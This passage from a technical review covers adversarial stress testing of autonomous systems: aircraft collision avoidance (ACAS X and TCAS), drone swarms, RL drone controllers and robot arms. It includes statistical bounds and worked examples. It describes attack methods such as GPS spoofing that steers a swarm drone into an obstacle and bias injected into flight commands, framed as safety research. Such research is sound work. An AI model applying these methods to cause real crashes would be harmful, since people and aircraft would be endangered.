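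The state s has to include everything that affects what happens next. The reinforcement-learning follower had a memory layer, and the adversary had to act without seeing the layer's contents or the road friction. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, had a similar problem with aircraft software whose internal state was hidden. They used the list of random seeds supplied so far as the state, because replaying those seeds always returns the simulator to the same point.

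The reduction breaks down if the policy under test keeps learning. Each update changes π_v and therefore T_α, so a move that caused a crash before an update may be harmless after it. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers et al., 2017) explains that single-agent algorithms are sufficient when the other agents aren't learning, but lose their guarantees when the others adapt. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that agents which ignore each other's learning can, in theory, fail to converge, yet sometimes do well in practice. Two adversaries that learn separately create the same difficulty for each other. Controlling both with a single algorithm avoids this.

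A test result therefore applies only to the version of the policy that was tested. Gleave and colleagues describe freezing a model after validation as standard practice in safety-critical systems. When they retrained a policy against an adversary that had beaten it, the new version resisted that adversary, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that could beat it.

### What the adversary tries to achieve

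The simplest objective is to make the policy do its job badly. If r_v is the policy's own reward and φ stands for the adversary's weights, the adversary solves

minimise over φ: E[Σ γᵗ r_v(s_t)].

This needs no new measurements, but poor performance is not the same as danger. An arm that stops whenever its neighbour moves may receive no reward without harming anyone. An arm that brushes against a person's hand and then finishes the job may still receive nearly full reward.

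A safety margin measures danger directly. Let x = (x₁, …, x_T) be the sequence of disturbances, a term that Corso and colleagues use for anything the adversary controls, including other agents' movements, wind and sensor noise. If m(s) is the distance left before state s counts as a failure, the adversary solves

minimise over x: the smallest value of m(s_t) during the run.

When failure depends on more than one measurement, the margin has to combine them. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The usual margin at each moment is the larger of d_h − 500 and d_v − 100, where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet. Two aircraft 700 feet apart at the same altitude have a margin of 200, while two aircraft 250 feet apart vertically, one directly above the other, have a margin of 150, so the second pair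 looks closer to failure. If each separation is divided by its limit and 1 is subtracted, the margins become 0.4 and 1.5, and the first pair looks closer. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate this kind of measure, and a search may then focus on the wrong encounters.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. It needs a model, p(x_t | s_t), of how probable each disturbance is in normal operation, and solves

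maximise over x: p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · … · p(x_T | s_T), subject to the run ending in failure.

Lee and colleagues turn this into a reward that a learning algorithm can use:

- log p(x_t | s_t) for each disturbance;
- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in failure;
- −d if the run ends without one, where d measures how far it was from failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failing run earns the highest total of any failing run. The gap between R_E and −d must be large enough for an unlikely failure to earn more than a likely safe run. Anyone implementing the method should check the sign of the logarithm, because Corso and colleagues, in their general formula, and Koren and colleagues, in their aircraft example, both print it reversed, which would favour improbable disturbances.

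### A worked example

Suppose an arm must stay at least 10 cm from a second arm, and the clearance starts at 30 cm. In each of the next two seconds, the second arm stays still (probability 0.90), reaches slowly (0.09) or reaches fast (0.01), independently of what it did before. The policy under test doesn't move the first arm away, so a slow reach reduces the clearance by 11 cm and a fast one by 18 cm. The last column gives the total adaptive stress testing reward with R_E = 0 and d in centimetres.

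| Second arm's moves | Probability | Final clearance | Margin | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| still, still | 0.81 | 30 cm | +20 cm | −20.2 |
| one slow, one still | 0.081 in each order | 19 cm | +9 cm | −11.5 |
| one fast, one still | 0.009 in each order | 12 cm | +2 cm | −6.7 |
| slow, slow | 0.0081 | 8 cm | −2 cm | −4.8 |
| one slow, one fast | 0.0009 in each order | 1 cm | −9 cm | −7.0 |
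| fast, fast | 0.0001 | 0 cm (contact) | −10 cm | −9.2 |

An adversary that minimises the margin picks two fast reaches, which end in contact. Adaptive stress testing picks two slow reaches, which break the rule by only 2 cm but are 81 times as likely. The contact is more useful for deciding how much padding the arm needs, and the slow reaches for predicting what will go wrong first.

The answer depends heavily on the probabilities. If slow reaches had a probability of 0.01 and fast ones 0.09, the contact would be the most likely failure, even though the total probability of failure would still be 1%. Koren and colleagues note that the method is limited by its need for accurate models of everyone in the scene. Such models may be hard to get for a new robot cell, where nobody has yet recorded how people and machines move around the arm.

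### What a failure proves

Lee and colleagues' search returns the seeds that led to the failure. Anyone with the same simulator and the same frozen software can replay them and reproduce the failure without trusting the search. This proves that at least one sequence of disturbances makes the system fail in that simulator. It doesn't show that the real machine would fail, since the simulator may have left out something important. Lee and colleagues' simulator, for example, omitted the early traffic alerts that pilots receive, so some of the sudden manoeuvres it produced were even less likely in reality than in the model.

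A discovered failure also doesn't show how often such failures occur. Lee and colleagues tested a collision-avoidance system by searching 100 two-aircraft encounters, with starting positions drawn from a statistical model of US air traffic, and found a near mid-air collision in 18. In nearly six million encounters from that model, a later version of the system had a near mid-air collision about once in 5,700. The rate in the search was about 1,000 times higher, mostly because the search chose the pilots' manoeuvres instead of sampling them at random. Similarly, Kuutti and colleagues' 11,227 collisions in 50,000 episodes don't mean that the imitation policy would crash in 22% of ordinary drives.

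Koren and colleagues argue that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of all the others, since none is more likely. This limit applies to each failure separately but not to their total. Ten thousand different failures with a probability of one in a million each would add up to 1%. The limit also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, not just a fairly likely one.

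### Why a search can miss a failure

In the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near mid-air collision was impossible or their algorithm had missed one. The two-arm example shows how easily a search can miss a failure. A search might start with the second arm still and repeatedly make whichever single change raises the reward most. It would first change one of the seconds to a fast reach, raising the reward from −20.2 to −6.7. Any further single change would lower the reward, so the search would stop 2 cm short of a failure, although four of the nine possible sequences are failures.

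This is a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves though better ones exist. Setting R_E to 10 removes it here. Adding a slow reach to the fast one then raises the total to 3.0, and replacing the fast reach with another slow one raises it to 5.2, the maximum. Real problems have far more sequences and many local optima, so Corso and colleagues favour algorithms that combine a broad search with local improvement.

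A badly scaled reward can make even a perfect search miss failures. If d is in metres and R_E is 0, keeping the second arm motionless earns −0.4, which is more than any of the failures earns. The adversary would correctly maximise its reward and report no failures.

Sometimes a search finds no failure because it ended too soon. If Kuutti and colleagues had stopped each run at 2,400 episodes instead of 2,500, they would probably have reported a third speed range in which the reinforcement-learning follower never crashed.

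### What clean random trials prove

Random trials are less likely to find a failure than an adversarial search, but if they find none, they put a statistical bound on how often the policy fails. If a policy fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n clean trials, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure probability per trial. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call this the Rule of Three and describe it as very accurate for large n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 patients without complications.

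The followers' 10 hours of manual tests without a collision amount to 120 five-minute episodes. If those episodes were independent, the 95% upper bound on the collision probability is 3/120, or 2.5% per episode. A policy that crashed on average once every 40 episodes, or every 3 hours and 20 minutes, would have had about a 5% chance of completing the tests without a collision. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million collision-free episodes, or 250,000 hours.

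Corso and colleagues instead give Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid but much looser when there are no failures. For 120 clean trials, it gives a bound of about 12%. A bound of one in a thousand requires about 1.8 million clean trials, compared with 3,000 under the Rule of Three.

The 3/n bound applies only to the distribution the trials came from, so the 2.5% bound holds for the engineers' mixture of manoeuvres, not for motorway traffic. Trials that repeat nearly the same situation aren't independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials.

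The bound is also invalid for trials chosen by an adversary, because each choice depends on earlier results and the trials no longer represent normal operation. If the stuck search in the two-arm example repeats its one fast reach 1,000 times, it finds no failures, and 3/n gives a bound of 0.3%, although the true failure probability is 1%.

A tester can correct for a biased choice of trials if its probabilities are known. Importance sampling draws sequences from a distribution q that produces more failures, then gives each failure a weight of p(x)/q(x):

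estimated failure probability = (1/N) · Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the trials that failed.

In the example, making the three moves equally likely raises the share of failed trials from 1% to 44%. The weighted estimate still averages 1% and reaches a given precision with about a twentieth of the trials. However, q must assign a nonzero probability to every failure that could occur naturally. A trained adversary that always makes the same move in the same state gives most sequences zero probability, and weighting cannot account for failures in sequences the adversary never tries.

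### The cost of adding agents

Falsification searches for one x that causes a failure. Failure-probability estimation measures how often an x drawn from p causes a failure. Formal verification aims to prove that no permitted x causes a failure. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues classifies falsification and estimation as sampling-based methods, and reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system can enter, as a formal method.

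In falsification, adding a second adversary with the same choices as the first squares the number of possible sequences, so 10³⁵ becomes 10⁷⁰. The search may still be quick if failures are common, since it only has to find one. To reduce the work, Corso and colleagues describe a method in which the tester solves a separate problem for each neighbour paired with the system under test, then combines the solutions. A simple combination, such as an average, can miss failures that require two neighbours at once, so the tester also trains a correction on the full scene. Lee and colleagues found failures of this kind in three-aircraft encounters, where messages exchanged between pairs of aircraft conflicted. All three aircraft then received the same vertical rate to follow, so following it did not separate them.

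The number of random trials needed to estimate the probability of failure doesn't depend on the number of agents, so three million clean trials give the same bound with two drones as with twenty. But with more agents, each trial takes longer to simulate, and the tester needs a realistic model of how all the agents behave together. If one pilot's turn makes another pilot turn, modeling the two separately will give the wrong probabilities.

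Verification usually scales worst as agents are added, because it has to cover every possible state. An agent moving on a flat surface has four position and velocity variables. Dividing each into ten intervals gives 10⁴ cells for one agent and 10¹² for three. Practical tools avoid listing every cell where they can, but Lee and colleagues report that users often simplify the model or verify only part of the system. The proof then applies only to the simplified model or the part verified. If a theorem prover finds no proof, the question remains open, much as it does after a search that finds no failure.

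### When a failure is informative

An adversary with enough freedom can make any policy fail. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. A failure is evidence of a weakness in the policy only if a reasonable policy would have avoided it, so the tester needs limits on the adversary, a rule for assigning fault, or both.

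For driving, the Stanford AI Lab points to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which turns rules such as not hitting the car ahead into mathematical conditions. Where no such rules exist, another system can serve as the standard. Lee and colleagues ran two collision-avoidance systems in parallel simulations with the same seeds, and rewarded the search for finding encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. These failures were avoidable, at least in the sense that the other system avoided them. The method misses any weakness the two systems share.

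Gleave and colleagues found especially clear evidence of a fault in a simulated game in which one humanoid robot tries to run past another. Their adversary fell to the ground and stayed there, yet it beat the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. They then replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed value and left its policy unchanged. This runner won 99% of its games against the same adversary, so the original could have won by ignoring the robot on the floor. Removing the information is not a general fix, because the normal opponent then won 78% of games.

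Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games because, in a cooperative activity such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable. Two arms that share a table, or drones that share a landing site, usually cooperate too. A policy that relies on its neighbour to keep clear may be the right one for the job, and an adversary that exploits this reliance will cause failures that retraining should not remove.

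Limits on the adversary that are too strict make a clean result less useful. If the second arm in the example could make only one slow reach, the clearance would never fall below 19 cm and no search would find a failure. That result would be correct for an arm limited to that reach, but the policy's failure to move away would remain undiscovered.

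## Simulated tests of aircraft and drones

Automated searches for failures in vehicle controllers go back at least to 1992, when Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong used a genetic algorithm to test the controller of a simulated autonomous vehicle. A genetic algorithm keeps the most promising candidates from each round and recombines or alters them to make the next. Each candidate was a set of faults in the vehicle, and the algorithm looked for combinations that produced noteworthy behaviour. The controller consisted of hand-written behaviours, and the adversary introduced faults instead of controlling another vehicle. Adaptive stress testing later included other aircraft in the search.

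### Two and three aircraft on a collision course

Airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off when a collision looks likely. US rules require the current system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), on turbine-powered aircraft with more than 30 seats. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) describe its logic as a collection of heuristic rules and note that the effects of changing any of them are hard to predict.

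Engineers used dynamic programming to develop the successor, ACAS X. They built a probabilistic model of how encounters develop, and a program used it to calculate the best advice for each situation, balancing the risk of collision against needless alerts. ACAS X is therefore not a neural-network policy, and it didn't learn from demonstrations or by trial and error.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X that the US Federal Aviation Administration supplied as compiled programs. Every aircraft in the simulation carried the same system and had perfect sensors. Each search kept the starting positions fixed and varied the pilots' turns, climbs, descents and changes of speed. When the first advisory arrived, a pilot carried on as before for five seconds and then followed the vertical instruction exactly, though the search could still vary the turns and speed. For later changes in the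 advice, the delay was three seconds.

To find the most likely failure, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of action sequences and runs more trials on the promising branches. The search simulated each two-aircraft encounter 2,000 times, for up to 50 seconds of flight. The adversary influenced both pilots, including the one ACAS X was meant to protect. In the lead-car experiment, an equivalent adversary would also press the follower's pedals until the policy took over.

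The clearest failures among the 18 near mid-air collisions involved an altitude crossing. In one, ACAS X advised an aircraft to climb, but the aircraft dropped below the other one during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The climb then took it towards the other aircraft, and ACAS X reversed its advice too late to help.

In other encounters, one pilot flew hard in the opposite direction to the advice during the delay. ACAS X seemed to resolve most of these cases, and usually failed only when the manoeuvre was very aggressive. In others, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different altitudes when one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other. These last encounters are weak evidence of a fault because too little time remained for any advice to work. ACAS X could intervene earlier, but pilots would then receive more alerts in harmless encounters. The altitude crossings are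 more informative because obeying the advice made the situation worse.

The search also reports how likely each failure is under the traffic model. For the altitude crossing described above, the figure was 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is a probability density, not a probability. It can help rank similar encounters, but it doesn't mean that one encounter in 2 × 10¹⁷ ends this way.

Lee and colleagues found 25 near mid-air collisions in 100 encounters between three aircraft, up from 18 with two aircraft. The increase can't be attributed to the third aircraft alone, because the three-aircraft tests also used a different model for the starting positions and only 1,000 simulations per encounter, half as many as before. The new model placed the aircraft at equal angles around a circle, all heading for the centre, so that they would meet after about 40 seconds if none took avoiding action.

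Some of the 25 failures came from the conflicting messages between pairs of aircraft. Normally only one aircraft receives conflicting messages, and it stays level while the others climb or descend around it. In these failures, all three aircraft received them. The developers of ACAS X already knew about this problem, so the search had independently found a real design flaw. In another encounter, one aircraft was caught between a second below it and a third descending from above, and Lee and colleagues could not say whether there was any satisfactory way out.

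They also compared tree search with random simulation, a comparison the 2020 car experiment lacked. Both methods had the same computing time on the same laptop and simulated the same kind of two-aircraft encounters. Tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the time limit increased, while random simulation found none at any limit.

### How ACAS X and TCAS fail differently

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions for encounters in which a later ACAS X prototype failed and TCAS did not. They kept the ten highest-scoring sequences from each start, or 27,000 in total. Twenty-eight of these, from 10 starts, ended in a near mid-air collision only when the aircraft used ACAS X. A search for the opposite result found 39 sequences, from 22 starts, in which only TCAS failed.

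Lee and colleagues describe the second result as 39.3% more failures and find it reassuring. It is weak evidence on its own, because if the two systems were equally likely to produce each of the 67 failures, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 39 would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Failures from the same start are also likely to resemble one another, so counting starts is fairer. A split as uneven as 10 to 22 starts would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Better evidence that ACAS X is safer comes from large sets of simulated encounters, the largest with 75 million, in which it reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54%.

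The search is more useful for showing how each system fails. In one encounter, two aircraft were moving vertically towards each other, each at more than 70 feet per second. TCAS gave no advice and they passed safely. ACAS X advised both to level off, but at those speeds the vertical gap changes by at least 700 feet during a five-second delay. The aircraft had already crossed in altitude when ACAS X strengthened its advice in the same direction, which brought them back together. In other encounters, TCAS avoided the collision by giving its advice earlier. ACAS X tends to give advice later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending quickly.

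TCAS had trouble with reversals. In one encounter it issued advice just as two aircraft crossed in altitude, so obeying it brought them closer. It then reversed the advice, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded. Following the reversed advice made them cross a third time, in a near mid-air collision. Lee and colleagues suspect that TCAS's slower tracking contributed. Both systems have to estimate the other aircraft's vertical speed from altitudes rounded to 25 feet, but ACAS X uses a more accurate method.

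These results apply to the version of ACAS X for large aircraft with pilots. Katz and colleagues describe other versions for unmanned aircraft, which use lower climb and descent rates and also advise turns. A drone that carries out the advice automatically wouldn't have the five-second pilot delay, so the altitude-crossing failures may be rarer. But the turn advice could cause failures that a test of vertical advice can't find.

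### Disturbances that spread through a swarm

A drone in a swarm can cause a collision without being near it, because the other drones adjust their movements to stay in formation. SwarmFlawFinder tests swarm algorithms by using external drones to disturb the swarm and expose flaws in the algorithms' logic. The adversary is another vehicle, as in the lead-car experiment, but the algorithms being tested are programmed rather than learned.

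Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) argue in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* that using an external drone to attack a swarm is costly and that intruder detection can stop it. These objections matter less for safety testing than for security, since a stray delivery drone could disturb a swarm without anyone intending an attack. Their tools, SwarmFuzzGraph and SwarmFuzzBinary, instead give one member of the swarm a false GPS position. That member avoids collisions, much as the attacker did in *D4+*, while another member hits an obstacle or a third drone.

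The tested algorithms calculate each drone's velocity by adding several components. One points towards the destination, another away from anything too close, and a third towards neighbours that are too far away. Suppose a drone is passing an obstacle, and avoidance pushes it right at 1.5 m/s while the pull towards a distant neighbour moves it left at 0.5 m/s. The drone moves right at 1 m/s and gets past. If a false position for the neighbour triples the pull to 1.5 m/s, the push and pull cancel and the drone flies straight at the obstacle. Yao and colleagues show a collision of this kind in a simulated swarm of five drones, with position errors of 5 and 10 metres.

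SwarmFuzzGraph first ranks pairs of drones by how strongly one influences the other, then adjusts the false signal by gradient descent to bring the second drone closer to a collision. With the Vicsek swarm algorithm, it found a vulnerability 48.8% of the time on average. With the Olfati-Saber algorithm, it found none, so a developer with only this tool might have judged that algorithm safe.

SwarmFuzzBinary did find collisions, with average success rates of 60.2% and 86.5% on the two algorithms. It looks for two settings of the false signal that make a drone pass an obstacle on opposite sides. Some setting between them should cause a collision, so it repeatedly halves the interval to find one. The earlier result was clean because its search method assumed a particular pattern of influence between drones and needed careful tuning.

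Choosing which pairs to test first raised the success rate more than tenfold for SwarmFuzzGraph and more than fivefold for SwarmFuzzBinary. The directed search for signal settings then cut each tool's running time by a factor of about three or more. Both tools succeeded more often with larger swarms and larger position errors.

Both swarm algorithms were programmed, and the adversary was a false signal to one drone, not a separate hostile aircraft. That drone's neighbours respond to the false positions it reports. A stricter test of the swarm algorithm would have the drone fly the disturbing path and report its true positions, so that false data could not explain a neighbour hitting an obstacle.

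### Learned policies with a false position

Two studies by researchers at Cranfield University tested policies trained by reinforcement learning to fly a simulated drone past moving obstacles. The obstacles could represent other drones, but they follow preset paths and aren't adversarial. The adversary changes what the policy observes.

The policy receives three things: the position of the goal relative to the drone, the position of the nearest obstacle relative to the drone, and the obstacle's velocity. The obstacle broadcasts its own position, while the drone gets its position from satellites. If P is the drone's true position and b the error, the policy receives

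goal − P − b and obstacle − P − b.

A single error in the drone's position therefore makes the goal and the obstacle appear shifted by the same amount, although the obstacle's own broadcast is correct. If the true gap is 3 m and the error places the drone 2 m further back, the policy acts as if the gap were 5 m.

Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, trained one ordinary policy and four robust ones. During the robust policies' training, an adversary contributed between 10% and 40% of each action. A separate algorithm switched between the five, favouring the policy whose estimates of future reward were least disturbed by an attack.

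The policies were trained with one moving obstacle and tested with four. A white-box attack altered all the observations. Over 100 episodes, switching increased the average number of flights without a conflict by about 5% compared with adversarial training and about 10% compared with another robust method. In a separate test, a false position added an error of 0.04 to 0.06 units at each step. The drone's protective radius was 1.5 units, so unless the errors accumulated, this was a very mild attack. The main result reported for this test is the reward, which combines route length with closeness to obstacles.

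*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* used larger position errors. The researchers trained a robust policy further, with gradually stronger perturbations of its observations. They then tested the resulting policy, CurAd, on false satellite positions that were not used in its training. With a constant error, CurAd reached its destination in 99% to 100% of flights. The best of the other robust policies did so in 20% to 24%, and the ordinary policy did better than that but far worse than CurAd. Training against one kind of disturbance had apparently made the other robust policies worse at handling another kind.

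"Success" in this test means reaching the destination within 500 steps, not avoiding collisions, as the researchers point out. CurAd's near-perfect score is surprising. If every part of the drone's navigation used the false position, a constant error would make the drone aim for a point offset from the true destination by the size of the error. Either the error was small compared with the distance that counted as arrival, or part of the simulation still used the true position. In the second case, the test would be easier than handling the same error on a real drone.

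A second attack made the drone appear further from the nearest obstacle than it was, with the error growing gradually to a maximum of 8 m. Most policies still reached the destination but took longer routes. CurAd's median flight took up to about 22% fewer steps than that of the best of the other robust policies. CurAd also had the smallest difference between its closest apparent approach to an obstacle and its closest real one. That difference is an imperfect measure of safety because the attack only switched on near obstacles, so a policy could score well by keeping away from them.

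The maximum error is very large for such a small scene. In training, the drone flew from around (0, 2, 5) to (10, 10, 5.5), a distance of about 12.8 units. If those units are metres, an 8 m error is nearly two-thirds of that distance. The researchers also chose the final version of CurAd from three saved versions based on how well each avoided conflicts, which may have made its results look somewhat better than they would in new scenarios.

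Neither study trained an obstacle to fly as an adversary, but they had most of what such a test needs, including a learned policy that could be frozen, moving obstacles that report their positions, and a measure of clearance. The tester would train the obstacle's movements and leave all the observations correct.

### Altered commands

Salehi and Pattabiraman also tested learned controllers, but attacked the commands instead of the observations. The task was to fly a simulated quadcopter to randomly chosen points. A mission succeeded if the drone came within 5 m of its destination in time without crashing. They compared an ordinary reinforcement-learning controller, an earlier controller called ARMOR designed to resist false sensor readings, and ASGARD, whose monitor is a small network that corrects the commands.

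| Altered command | Range of bias | Ordinary controller: completed / crashed | ARMOR: completed / crashed | ASGARD: completed / crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | −4 to 4 | 18% / 69% | 25% / 57% | 95% / 0% |
| Roll | −1 to 1 | 19% / 80% | 23% / 75% | 94% / 0% |
| Thrust | −5 to 5 | 61% / 3% | 68% / 0% | 97% / 0% |
| Speed gain | −15 to 15 | 64% / 35% | 85% / 14% | 94% / 0% |
| All four | −1 to 1 | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 67% / 10% |

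The rows show why a test should count crashes separately from failed missions. With altered thrust, the ordinary controller crashed in only 3% of missions, but in another 36% the drone neither crashed nor reached its destination. The rows don't show which command is most vulnerable, because the biases have different ranges and the longest attacks ranged from 60 to 150 seconds.

A third measure, the average drift during the attack, is misleading on its own. For the ordinary controller, drift averaged 0.61 m when the attack altered only thrust and 0.36 m when it altered all four commands. The combined attack crashed the drone every time, and its drift was probably lower because a crash ends the mission before the drone can drift far.

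ASGARD also coped with some attacks it hadn't trained on. A version trained only on altered pitch completed 80% of missions with altered roll, 60% with altered thrust and 91% with altered gain. But a version trained only on altered gain completed just 44% of missions with altered pitch. When the roll bias grew gradually instead of starting suddenly, ASGARD completed every mission and ARMOR crashed in every one.

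Salehi and Pattabiraman set ranges for the biases but do not describe a search for the most damaging sequence within them. A learned disturbance did far more damage to Jian and colleagues' robot claw than random noise did, so ASGARD could do much worse against a trained adversary. That adversary should target the controller and the correcting network together. This would still test resistance to tampering, since no other aircraft takes part.

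### Obstacle courses designed by a search

In the UAV Testing Competition, which began in 2024, the adversary is the program that places boxes around the drone's route. The system under test, PX4-Avoidance, is open source and uses a stereo camera. Shrinah and Eder (2025) explain in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* that its route planner uses the 3DVFH* algorithm. Each time the planner runs, it builds a tree of possible paths and chooses among them with a programmed cost function, so it is not a learned policy.

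One simulated flight can take several minutes, so the organisers limited each program to 200 simulations per mission in 2024 and 100 in the following two years. They counted a test as critical if the drone came within 1.5 m of a box. For scoring, they simulated each selected test three times and awarded 5 points for a gap below 0.25 m, 2 for a gap of up to 1 m and 1 for a gap of up to 1.5 m. The score for a test was

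10 × average points / (number of boxes² × average flight time in minutes).

A five-minute flight that passes within 0.25 m of one of two boxes scores 50/(4 × 5) = 2.5. With three boxes, the same flight scores 1.1. The formula gives higher scores to simpler scenes, in which an engineer can more easily see what went wrong.

A program could still earn a high score by repeating one successful trick, much as the lead-car adversary repeated one kind of crash. The organisers addressed this problem differently each year. In 2024 they reduced the score when the drone's flight paths were too similar. In 2025 they ranked the programs separately on danger and diversity, with danger counting for 75% of the result. In 2026 danger counted for 50%, variety in the boxes 25% and variety in the flight paths 25%.

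Shrinah and Eder won in 2025 with a method that relied on knowledge of the planner. The planner favours directions close to the goal, so they placed the first box across the route with one-third of its length on one side and two-thirds on the other. The drone then tended to go around the short end. A second box, at right angles to the first, stopped the drone from moving away afterwards and forced it into a tight S-shaped path. They first tried layouts in a simplified simulator, which ran the real planner with a rough model of the drone's motion and was about ten times faster than the full simulator. They used the full simulator only for promising layouts.

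*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* replaces the simplified simulator with a neural network that predicts how close the drone will come to the boxes. The network was trained on 2,716 random box layouts around one straight flight. To use it on another mission, the program rotates and shifts part of the new route to line up with the original. It then generates many layouts, keeps those with a predicted gap below 1.5 m, favours variety when choosing among them, and checks the final choices in the full simulator.

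Of 900 layouts checked this way, 375 (about 42%) were critical, compared with about 10% of the random layouts. This fourfold improvement excludes the simulations used to train the network. With those included, the method found 640 critical layouts in 3,616 simulations, while random generation would have found about 353, so the advantage so far is about 1.8 times. It would grow if testers reused the network on more missions.

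The typical prediction error was 0.5 m on layouts like those in training, but between 0.7 and 1.5 m on the three competition missions, which is large when the limit for a critical test is 1.5 m. The error was smallest on the mission that crossed the obstacle area only once. On the others, the drone came back through the area, and the network had no information about the later passes. Even so, at least a third of the chosen layouts on each mission were critical, so a rough prediction can still save a lot of simulation.

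Under the competition's rules, the method would have come first in 2024 and 2025 and second in 2026. In 2026, its box layouts were the most varied of the four programs on all three missions, but its flight paths ranked third for variety on one mission and last on the other two, because many different layouts made the drone fly in similar ways. A program called TLQD produced far more varied flights, but usually fewer critical ones.

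Fault is easier to assign than in the ACAS X tests because the boxes don't move. If the drone has a safe route or room to stop, it is at fault for coming too close.

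## Simulated tests with another robot or a person near the arm

Another robot or a person near the arm moves, unlike the boxes in the drone competition, which stay where the tester puts them. Either may also need the same object as the arm, and may touch the arm without anything having gone wrong. These differences give an adversary more ways to cause a failure and make it harder to tell which failures the arm could have avoided.

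In 2017 Pinto, Davidson and two co-authors introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which trains a policy against an adversary that creates harder situations than the policy would meet by chance and adapts as the policy improves. Three of the four researchers also used physical robots as adversaries for grasping that year. Jian and colleagues extended the method to tasks that reward only success, with an adversary that could control a whole second arm.

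### Two arms and one block

In DoubleArmPick, Jian and colleagues' simulated task, the right arm has 50 time steps to pick up a block and move it to a target on the table or in the air. The block and target start in random positions. Learning this by trial and error is slow because random movements almost never carry the block to the target. The researchers therefore used hindsight experience replay, which relabels the outcome of a failed attempt as the goal, so that the attempt becomes an example of success at a different task.

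The left arm is the adversary and earns a reward when the right arm fails. Jian and colleagues limited the size of the disturbance in their claw experiment, but they set no limit here because they saw no good reason to scale down another robot's movements. They trained one policy for the right arm in alternation with the adversary, and an ordinary policy with the left arm locked in place.

The ordinary policy succeeded about 30% of the time against the trained adversary, roughly 30 percentage points less than when the left arm moved at random. The adversarially trained policy succeeded about 50% of the time against the adversary. It succeeded about 64% of the time against random movement, slightly less often than the ordinary policy.

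The comparison with random movement probably overstates the adversary's advantage. An arm that picks a new random action at every step mostly jitters near its starting point, just as a lead car with random pedal changes rarely brakes hard for long. A random arm making long sweeps across the table might do much more damage.

The ordinary policy was also at a disadvantage because the left arm never moved during its training. A third policy, trained beside a randomly moving arm, would have shown how much of the 20-point improvement came from the adversary rather than from training beside any moving arm.

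An experiment with a simpler robot suggests that such practice can matter a lot. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) simulated a robot that carries two boxes to a cart while a person walks on the other side of a road. Neither can cross the road, so the person can affect the robot only by being seen. They trained five robot policies beside a person who moved at random, and these policies scored close to the maximum of 6. They then trained three adversarial versions of the person against each policy. The average score fell by as much as 126%, to below zero, which is possible because the robot loses a little reward at every step. Typically the person loitered near the edge of the map and the robot froze.

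The person's position was irrelevant to the robot's task, so the robot was clearly at fault. Lim and Soh then trained robots beside a person who walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps at a time, covering much more of the area. This more varied movement removed the weakness without any adversarial training, and the lowest average score against any of the 15 adversaries was 5.27.

### Which failures are the arm's fault

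The left arm in DoubleArmPick learned two main tactics. If the block started near the left arm, the arm reached it first and pushed it off the table. If the block started near the right arm, the left arm stretched across the table and put itself between the right arm and the block.

Pushing the block off the table reveals little about the policy, because the left arm starts closer to the block and no policy can complete the task once the block is on the floor. Similarly, a driving test reveals little if the lead car brakes to a standstill when the follower has too little room to stop.

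Blocking is more informative, but only some of the resulting failures show a flaw in the policy. If there is a clear route around the left arm, or the left arm moves away in time, a reasonable policy would go around or wait. If the left arm covers every route for all 50 steps, the right arm can't succeed without pushing it, and stopping is probably the best option.

The reported success rates combine both tactics, but comparing the ordinary policy with the adversarially trained one gives a rough minimum for how many failures were avoidable. The trained policy succeeded about 20 percentage points more often against the same adversary, so in at least a fifth of attempts the ordinary policy failed where another policy could have succeeded. The other failures may or may not have been avoidable. The trained policy's 50% success rate may overstate its robustness, since it had practised against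 this adversary. In the *ARC* experiments on cars, a follower trained with a single adversary did badly against new ones.

The success rate also does not measure contact, which is a bigger problem. Jian and colleagues report that the trained policy sometimes pushed the other arm's gripper away to reach the block. This counts in the policy's favour, even though they intended the second arm to represent a person as well as a robot. A policy that has learned to push the other arm aside may be more dangerous than one that stalls. A safety version of this test should count contacts separately and forbid the adversary from touching the block.

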